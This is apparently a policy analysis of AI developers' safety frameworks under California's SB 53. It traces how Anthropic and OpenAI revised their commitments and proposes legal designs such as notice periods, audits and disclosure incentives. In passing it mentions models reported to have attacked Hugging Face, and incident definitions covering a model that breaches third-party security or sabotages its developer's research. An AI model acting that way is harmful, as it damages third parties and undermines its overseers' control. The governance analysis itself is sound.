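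There are also more innocent explanations. OpenAI uses the same document for the EU's code of practice, and the two legal regimes define risks differently from its own policy. Anthropic had reported four shortfalls in its first year under the voluntary policy. Under SB 53, each could have been a violation, with no exception for good faith. A company might want to keep a policy full of such procedural details outside that law's scope without planning to weaken its safeguards.

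### Can a policy labelled voluntary still count under SB 53?

California defines a frontier AI framework by its contents, so calling a policy voluntary does not take it outside the definition. OpenAI follows the statute's wording when it says its compliance document covers its "technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Anthropic's voluntary policy seems to fit that description, and Anthropic acknowledges that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements".

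A court would still probably accept Anthropic's choice of document. A developer that has published and clearly identified one document covering the required topics has met the duty to publish, and there is no obvious reason to bind it to every other safety document on its website. Anthropic also states that its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense and that it deals with statutory definitions elsewhere. If California enforced every ambitious plan developers published, they would publish fewer of them.

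The state would have a stronger argument if the designated document left out something the law requires. It could then argue that the voluntary policy had to fill the gap, or that the developer had no adequate framework at all. The state's argument would also be stronger if the developer had designated no document, which seems to have been OpenAI's situation before May 2026.

Labeling a promise voluntary offers much less protection against other claims. A customer or investor misled by a voluntary promise can sue over it as readily as over a statutory one. In the earlier example, moving a promise into a voluntary document would save the developer the $150,000 but leave it exposed to the $75 million. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists the company's pledge to governments in Seoul as a related commitment, so the policy is not purely a private matter.

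This makes the separation look odd as a plan to reduce liability. The companies may care more about SB 53 than the size of its fine suggests. Breaking California's AI safety law would bring a company worse publicity than departing from its own policy, and it could matter to a government customer.

### How the voluntary policies changed

Many of the important changes to developers' policies came before they could foresee SB 53, and all the changes discussed below were to voluntary policies rather than the documents the law covers. This suggests that fear of the law did not drive developers to weaken their policies.

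In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It had missed the three-month deadline by three days, and it explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing first. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a few weeks before, so Anthropic faced no new statute when it changed a rule it had found awkward.

OpenAI made a bigger set of changes in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. It would now release a high-risk model with suitable safeguards. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. It added the clause that lets it relax its safeguards in response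 to a rival's release.

The critic Gary Marcus said the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions. An unnamed safety researcher defended the change on persuasion because that risk is hard to measure before a release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that OpenAI no longer required tests of fine-tuned models but was glad to see the framework updated at all. None of them blamed the law. SB 53 would not be signed for another five months, and legislators had not yet added the duty to comply. Manipulation later reappeared in OpenAI's governance framework, probably because of the EU's code, so in this case the law seems to have restored a subject that OpenAI had dropped voluntarily.

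Anthropic's next change looks worse. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft by employees who already had access to the systems that handled them. Eight days later it announced that it was applying the standard to a new model. Under the old wording it might have had to delay the release or admit a departure, so it looks like the company was avoiding a broken promise, though no statute yet penalized breaking such a promise.

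Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, in February 2026, was the largest retreat because it dropped the implied promise to pause whenever Anthropic could not keep risk acceptably low. It also moved the company's most demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by state-backed hackers, into its recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, the first version already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed this if a rival was merely about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections.

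SB 53 was in force by then, so legal caution could have played some part. Anthropic sold shares to the public nine months later, and securities lawyers would prefer goals that are "not hard commitments". But other parts of the new policy make little sense as legal protection. Anthropic promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if it goes ahead. After a disaster, that admission would help the victims' lawyers. Anthropic also promised to pay for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had kept its main procedural commitments, which makes any lapse more likely to be discovered.

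Anthropic also retained a promise to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, or if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments that it cannot yet match. Since the promise still applies when competition eases, Anthropic probably weakened it because of competition. The threat of a lawsuit would be much the same however strong the competition was.

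Developers and governments also produced vague promises before these laws existed, without pressure from liability. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored sixteen companies on promises made from 2023 onwards, which carried no penalties. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected. But they found the promises so imprecisely worded that they had to devise their own tests of whether a company had kept them.

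### Karnofsky's account

The most detailed explanation of version 3.0 comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and led the rewrite at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explains why he personally thinks the old approach partly worked and partly backfired.

He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, which required work from many teams with other priorities. The goal was difficult but achievable. He thinks such goals worked mostly because everyone at the company knew they were public and leadership supported them, so anyone who endangered one would meet resistance.

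Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next important thresholds within two years, and staff understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He thought some rivals would treat such a pause as an opportunity.

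He also doubted that a pause would persuade governments to act, because a company that stopped work in what he calls a "grey zone" in the evidence might look alarmist. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

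People assessing Anthropic's models knew that an unwelcome finding could force the company to pause. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. Under the new policy, a risk report can describe a high risk without automatically triggering a pause.

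Karnofsky does not list legal exposure among his reasons for the change, but that proves little, since an employee would be unlikely to disclose his company's legal worries. The dates are better evidence, because he began pushing for the change in February 2025, before California's bill contained any duty to comply. The law may have affected the final wording a year later, but it is very unlikely to have given him the idea.

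His account should still worry anyone who wants to enforce these promises strictly. The people judging whether a model had crossed a threshold were under pressure because the promise was expensive to keep and embarrassing to break. If breaking it had also meant a lawsuit, they would have had even more reason to decide that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Karnofsky also hopes that practices companies adopt voluntarily will later become law, because legislators find it easier to require what developers already do. For that reason, a company less keen on regulation might avoid adopting any practice it would not want to become compulsory.

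A critic replied to Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He says he also warned them that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and that they dismissed him. If he is right, Anthropic benefited from seeming to have made a firm promise while the policy's text allowed it to back out, and it could have learned from his warning earlier. GovAI agreed that Anthropic had failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. But it concluded that admitting the limits was better than keeping a commitment the company would not follow, and it had already thought a pause unlikely.

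### The Astra pause

OpenAI kept an expensive promise in August 2026 when it slowed development of Astra, a model that might count as Critical under its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) says it did so "as required" by the framework. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development for safety reasons, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

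OpenAI described a partial pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant share of the work involving Astra. Other training and testing continued where they met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said the changes had brought "great cost and delays".

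The SB 53 fine can't explain this, because the pledge to halt was not in OpenAI's statutory framework. The fine was also much smaller than the costs involved. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing needed just to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, at least four times the maximum fine for one violation.

Other legal risks were more serious. Several state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that month about the Hugging Face attack, which gave the company a strong reason to follow its own rules closely. It also had a practical reason to tighten security after the attack. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the attack but that the attack had added urgency, so the framework alone may not explain them.

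Still, OpenAI declared a threshold possibly crossed even though this interrupted its Astra work, the opposite of what Karnofsky feared. Companies seem more willing to keep promises that delay them by only weeks, which may explain why OpenAI acted differently from Anthropic. OpenAI could resume the Astra work in stages as it met tougher security standards that were within its reach, while Anthropic was contemplating a pause of years to reach a standard that might be impossible.

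OpenAI announced the rewrite of its Preparedness Framework in the same month. It said it needed a broader approach covering safeguards throughout training, and Axios noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023. The rewrite may plausibly reflect learning from experience, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it would keep the promise to halt.

### More and clearer text as the deadlines approached

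Some developers published more as legal deadlines approached. According to Gallagher, xAI's first framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders. xAI published a fuller version in August, the month in which the EU's general safety duties took effect. Anthropic published its compliance framework just before SB 53 came into force, and OpenAI published its own about two months before the EU could begin to impose fines. The dates don't prove that the law caused these publications, and xAI was also six months late for a deadline it had set itself. But the timing fits poorly with the idea that legal exposure simply makes developers say less.

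Anthropic's voluntary policy also became more exact after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0 defined the threshold for automated research as the ability to compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced this with two tests. A model crosses the threshold if it could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Outsiders would find these tests easier to argue about than the old one. The new tests may also be harder for a model to meet, in which case Anthropic made its promise clearer but weaker.

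### Pipelines, chemical plants and privacy policies

American pipeline operators have been subject to a similar rule for decades. Federal regulations require each operator to write a manual for running and maintaining its pipelines, review it at least once a year, and follow it. An operator that doesn't follow its manual can violate this rule even where the manual is stricter than the rest of the regulations. For example, the regulations require operators to inspect certain emergency valves once each calendar year. If an operator's manual promises an inspection every six months and the operator inspects after nine, it has met the federal interval but broken its own manual, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise only one inspection a year.

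Pipeline operators have a clear incentive to promise less, but it can do only limited damage. An operator cannot avoid the yearly inspection by rewriting its manual, and the regulator can order it to amend an inadequate manual. It is also unclear how many operators act on the incentive, because nobody seems to have measured how many removed stricter rules after a penalty.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, can create the same temptation. Plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals must write procedures for maintaining their equipment and follow them. If a plant's procedure calls for an inspection every year and the industry's code allows five years, OSHA can cite the plant for waiting three. Copying the code would have protected the plant from that citation, but it would not have made an explosion less likely.

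OSHA has acknowledged a related danger, that companies may stop looking for safety problems for fear of creating evidence against themselves. In 2000 it adopted a policy of not routinely asking for companies' voluntary safety audits at the start of an inspection, and of not citing an employer for a violation that the employer had found through such an audit and corrected before the inspection. OSHA took the danger seriously enough to give up some of its enforcement power, but this is only a regulator's judgement, and it concerned audits rather than promises.

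Privacy policies offer better data because researchers can compare thousands of them. In *Privacy Policies over Time* (2021), Ryan Amos and colleagues studied more than a million policies spanning two decades, while the FTC was treating broken privacy promises as deception. The policies doubled in length, became harder to read, and consistently failed to disclose common tracking technologies. We would expect this if companies were protecting themselves by writing longer, less informative policies. But companies also began to collect far more data in those years, which would have lengthened even an honest policy.

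*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) examined more than 6,000 privacy policies from before and after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018. The later versions were longer, covered more practices and were on average more specific, though many companies covered more subjects in less detail. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have done something similar in their compliance frameworks. The improvement in privacy policies may not carry over to AI, however, because EU law prescribes much of what a privacy policy must disclose, whereas SB 53 lists topics and leaves the content to the developer.

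### What data would decide the matter

Researchers could start by coding each clause in every version of every framework for how firm the promise is and how burdensome it would be to keep. Different causes should produce different patterns of change. If legal exposure is the main cause, burdensome promises should disappear from statutory documents but remain in voluntary ones, as happened with OpenAI's pledge to halt. If competition is the main cause, they should disappear from both, especially soon after a rival releases a comparable model. If developers are learning from experience, they should change a rule after it has failed in practice, usually replacing it with a better one.

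Researchers would also need a comparison group. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to publish a framework under SB 53, so researchers could check whether those that publish one anyway make firmer promises, and whether they weaken those promises as their revenue approaches the threshold. Illinois will provide another test in 2028, when its audits make departures easier to detect without changing the duty to comply. However, there are only about a dozen frameworks to study, so a change of leadership at one company could hide the effect of a law.

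The text of the frameworks alone would not be enough to answer this question. Deleting a promised test from a framework but still running it does less harm than leaving the promise in and skipping the test, so researchers would need dated records of which tests and safeguards each developer actually used. Internal drafts could show who asked for a promise to be softened and why. The lawsuits against OpenAI may uncover some of this material, but legal advice is usually privileged, so a court is least likely to see the documents that would best reveal a legal motive.

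OpenAI's rewrite could provide an early clue. If OpenAI weakens its promise to halt, nobody will be able to tell whether the lawsuits, its competitors or the cost of the Astra pause led it to do so. If it keeps the promise despite all three, that would be good evidence that liability does not inevitably weaken a framework.

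## Rules that could enforce frameworks without rewarding weak ones

A developer that decides what goes into its own framework is safest if it promises little. A legislature could require certain promises, or it could make demanding promises less risky for a developer that honestly means to keep them. The main proposals take one of these two approaches, and some would also make departures easier to prove.

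### Minimum content

In the earlier example, a developer that risked $500 million in claims did not promise in its framework to pause, because pausing would have cost it $1 billion. If the law required every framework to include that promise, the developer would have to pause or break the law.

SB 53 has no such requirement. As the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out, a company could say in effect that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, which required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable risks. In September 2026, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Senate leaders to let the government, instead of AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI 2026).

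*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a system in which federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy already does for nuclear facilities. They would have six months to publish the first version.

A developer couldn't delete such a standard, and violating it would prove more than departing from the company's own framework does. Public officials would have chosen the precaution, as they did with California's rule about scaffold railings, so a court could more easily presume that a developer that ignored it was negligent.

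It is difficult to decide how specific a legal minimum should be. A rule such as "Outside experts must test every new model for biological risk before release" is easy to enforce but may become outdated. "Developers must take reasonable safeguards" will not become outdated, but the state would have to prove what was reasonable, which it can avoid under SB 53. A specific minimum may also become the most that any developer promises, since a cautious pipeline lawyer would advise promising no more.

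Congress has several proposals to consider. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a law in November that would require safety frameworks, add outside checks and let states go further (Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Anthropic has also circulated a draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and argued that the draft might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. The White House would rather work with the companies than regulate them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

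### What OpenAI asked California to add

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major AI lab to ask for changes to SB 53, according to The Next Web. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

A minimum duty would apply whatever a company's framework contained. If such a duty had been law in July, California could have sued OpenAI for failing to monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face, without first having to find a promise about monitoring that OpenAI had broken.

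OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, though. The model's conduct would have to be capable of getting past a third party's security and compromising that party's confidential information, so a model that sabotaged its own developer's research would not count. And because the request concerned monitoring and security, OpenAI could still rewrite the Preparedness Framework to drop its pledge to halt.

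A developer with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to monitor its models. Smaller competitors might struggle to pay for this, which would be a good objection if California extended the duty to start-ups. OpenAI told Governor Newsom in 2025 that young companies often could not absorb the costs of regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

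OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act on it.

### The December bill

On 7 December Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would limit how fast AI companies can use their models to build better ones. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that leading developers may devote to this work and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. California's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every three months, so they need not go out of date as quickly as limits fixed in a statute.

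The bill largely avoids the problem of weak frameworks because the state would set these limits and a developer could not amend them. To prove a violation of the cap, the state would compare two numbers. The parties could still argue about what to count, for example when an AI agent fixes a bug in the code that trains its successor.

Developers would also publish monthly reports on how much computing power they use for safety and how much for making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports. Such reports would have helped settle whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge to give a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team.

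Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. The advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project are sponsoring it with Bonta. On the same day, lawmakers announced a package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

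### The case for leaving SB 53 open-ended

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued for leaving SB 53 open-ended. He had criticised SB 1047, but in 2025 he praised the drafters of SB 53 for their restraint.

One reason for legislators not to prescribe specific tests is that methods of testing AI become outdated. If California had required a multiple-choice biology exam in 2024, developers might still be running it after every model had learned to pass. An open-ended law also lets companies try different methods, so legislators can later see which ones worked.

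Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in policies that do not work, and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for the laws that should follow it.

But a framework that promises almost nothing also provides almost no evidence. California could let developers choose their methods and still require them to make commitments that outsiders can check. For every capability threshold, a developer might have to name a test, a deadline for running it, and its response if a model crosses the threshold. The developer could choose all three and change them later. A framework with thresholds but no stated response, like xAI's in 2025, would not meet the requirement.

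In July 2025, a California Assembly committee proposed amendments that would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols, disclose when a model exceeded one, and document any measures they took in response. A developer could still have set its thresholds too high to matter, but critics would have had a specific threshold to challenge.

### Notice before a promise gets weaker

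SB 53 lets a developer publish a change up to 30 days after making it. California could instead require the developer to publish the change and the reasons for it 30 days before it takes effect. Anthropic promised in its 2024 policy to publish changes before they took effect, but not to give 30 days' notice.

This would settle which version applied on a given day, because every version would have a public starting date. It would also stop a developer from weakening a rule just before it became inconvenient. A 30-day notice requirement would have prevented Anthropic from narrowing its security standard in May 2025 eight days before applying it to a new model.

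It can be hard to tell whether a change weakens a framework, as with Anthropic's new tests for automated research. A rule could avoid this question by requiring a developer to comply with both the old and new versions during the 30 days. The rule would need an exception for emergencies in which following the old version would be dangerous.

Developers would object that a month is a long time to wait when rivals are releasing new models, but they could avoid most of the delay by planning ahead. A developer that can drop a promise with a month's notice also has little reason to avoid making it. But because developers could drop any promise this way, a notice requirement alone would not keep promises in a framework for long.

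### Reading ambiguity against the drafter

A legislature could also tell courts to read an unclear framework against the developer, as California courts already do with contracts when other rules don't settle the meaning. Under that rule, OpenAI would probably have lost its argument in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that it needed misalignment safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. The state would still have had to prove what OpenAI did.

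The idea has no prominent sponsor, although it would cost the state very little. Its weakness is that a developer can remove an ambiguity by writing something clear but weak, such as "We may seek outside input where appropriate." The rule would therefore work much better alongside requirements for minimum content.

Developers could fairly complain if they learned what their frameworks meant only after a release. The state could let them ask in advance and rely on the answer, as American taxpayers can by requesting a private ruling from the Internal Revenue Service. It should publish the answers so that other developers and critics can use them.

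### A duty to explain departures

Publicly traded American companies already have a duty like this for their codes of ethics. If a company waives its code for a senior executive, it must disclose the waiver within four business days. Ignoring a material departure that an executive officer knows about also counts as a waiver. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November, must therefore disclose waivers of its ethics code for senior executives, but this rule doesn't require it to disclose that a team skipped a safety test.

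An AI law could require a developer to publish a notice within a few days of discovering that it had departed from its framework, stating which promise it broke, why, and what it did instead. The notice would prove the departure, so any dispute could focus on whether the reason was good.

Few companies will volunteer such a notice if it simply brings a fine. To encourage disclosure, the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives the punitive part of a penalty when a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. The agency can still take back any money the company saved through the violation, and it doesn't offer this relief for repeated violations or those that cause serious harm.

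Protection of this kind can also encourage stricter promises. Suppose a developer would gain $5 million in reputation from a promise it means to keep, but has a 10% chance of breaking it by accident. The fine is $140 million, and the state has a 50% chance of finding out. The expected cost is

0.1 × 0.5 × $140 million = $7 million

so the developer leaves the promise out. If prompt disclosure cuts the fine by 90%, to $14 million, a developer that always discloses has an expected cost of

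0.1 × $14 million = $1.4 million

and the promise becomes worth making.

After an accidental departure, the developer would also have good reason to admit it, since admitting it would cost $14 million and hiding it would cost $70 million on average. But if the state had only a 10% chance of finding out, hiding it would also cost $14 million on average.

The protection should cover mistakes and emergencies, but not a decision to skip a test to meet a launch date. Otherwise, a developer could choose to break its promises and pay the reduced fine.

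### Outside audits

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A June House draft to override state laws would have required audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September also want mandatory audits, but they want states to keep the power to pass stricter laws.

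An auditor with access to internal records is much more likely than a journalist to notice a skipped test. But if the auditor checks only whether a company followed its framework, the company can get a clean report by promising less. An audit discourages weak frameworks only if the auditor also reports whether the framework is adequate.

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September have agreed to voluntary audits. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the external auditor assesses whether a company's controls on its models are working and reports to an independent committee of its board. Whether the controls work may matter more to the public than whether the company followed its framework, but they are separate questions. An auditor could find the controls effective even though the company had skipped a promised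 test, or find that a company had followed its framework and was still unsafe.

Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will set these standards themselves, and the standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

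President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. A court could not punish a company under the accord for never hiring an auditor. But if the company told customers it had hired one, it could face a claim for deception.

It also matters who chooses the auditors. A California Senate committee analysis described a 2025 bill under which the state would enrol and publicly list AI auditors, in case a later law required audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would instead place independent examiners inside the companies, as the federal government does at large banks. These examiners could notice a missing test before release, while the company could still run it.

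### Larger penalties

A fine deters a deliberate departure only if

fine > saving ÷ chance of detection

If skipping a test saves a developer $5 million and the state has a 10% chance of finding out, the fine must be more than $50 million to deter the developer. If audits raise that chance to 80%, a fine of just over $6.25 million is enough. A state that pays for better detection can therefore impose much smaller fines, which also makes developers less afraid to make commitments.

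A fine based on revenue suits companies of very different sizes. A fine of 1% would be $5 million for a developer with $500 million in revenue, California's threshold, and $140 million for one with $14 billion. The EU already bases its maximum fine on revenue, but trade groups called even California's $1 million maximum excessive.

If a state only raised its fines, developers would have more reason to keep easy promises in their frameworks and delete demanding ones. The state could partly avoid this by reserving the revenue-based fine for developers that fall below a legal minimum, since they cannot delete that minimum. For promises beyond it, the state could set the fine just high enough to make breaking them unprofitable. For example, if the law required two tests and a developer promised five, the developer would risk a very large fine for skipping a required test and a modest one for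 skipping any of the other three.

### A model released a week early

Suppose a developer with $14 billion in revenue promises in its framework that outside biologists will finish testing each model before release. The biologists expect to finish testing its latest model on 10 March, but the developer releases it on 3 March.

One design raises SB 53's maximum fine to 1% of revenue and changes nothing else. The other also requires annual audits and 30 days' notice of changes, and it cuts the fine by 90% for developers that had a good reason for a departure and promptly explain it.

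| What the developer does | Larger fine only | Larger fine, notice, audits and protection |
|---|---|---|
| Releases early to replace an older model with a dangerous security flaw, and says so that day | Up to $140 million | Up to $14 million |
| Releases early to beat a rival, and tells nobody | Up to $140 million, if the state finds out | Up to $140 million, and an auditor will probably find out |
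| On 2 March, publishes a new framework requiring only that the test has *begun* | No departure | A departure, because the old promise applies until 1 April |

With only the larger fine, the developer that rewrote its promise the day before does best, while the one that had a good reason and admitted the departure risks $140 million. A court could reduce that fine, but the developer could not rely on that. The second design gives the honest developer a much better outcome and makes the last-minute rewrite useless.

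The biologists might report on 10 March that the model can help someone make a pathogen. Under the second design, the honest developer's notice of 3 March would show what the developer knew when it released the model and why it went ahead, which could help either side in a negligence case. The reduced fine would not protect the developer from claims by anyone injured with the model's help.

Neither design stops a developer that plans far enough ahead. It could publish the weaker promise at the end of January, wait 30 days and release the model on 3 March without departing from its framework. To prevent that, the law itself would have to require developers to finish the test before release.
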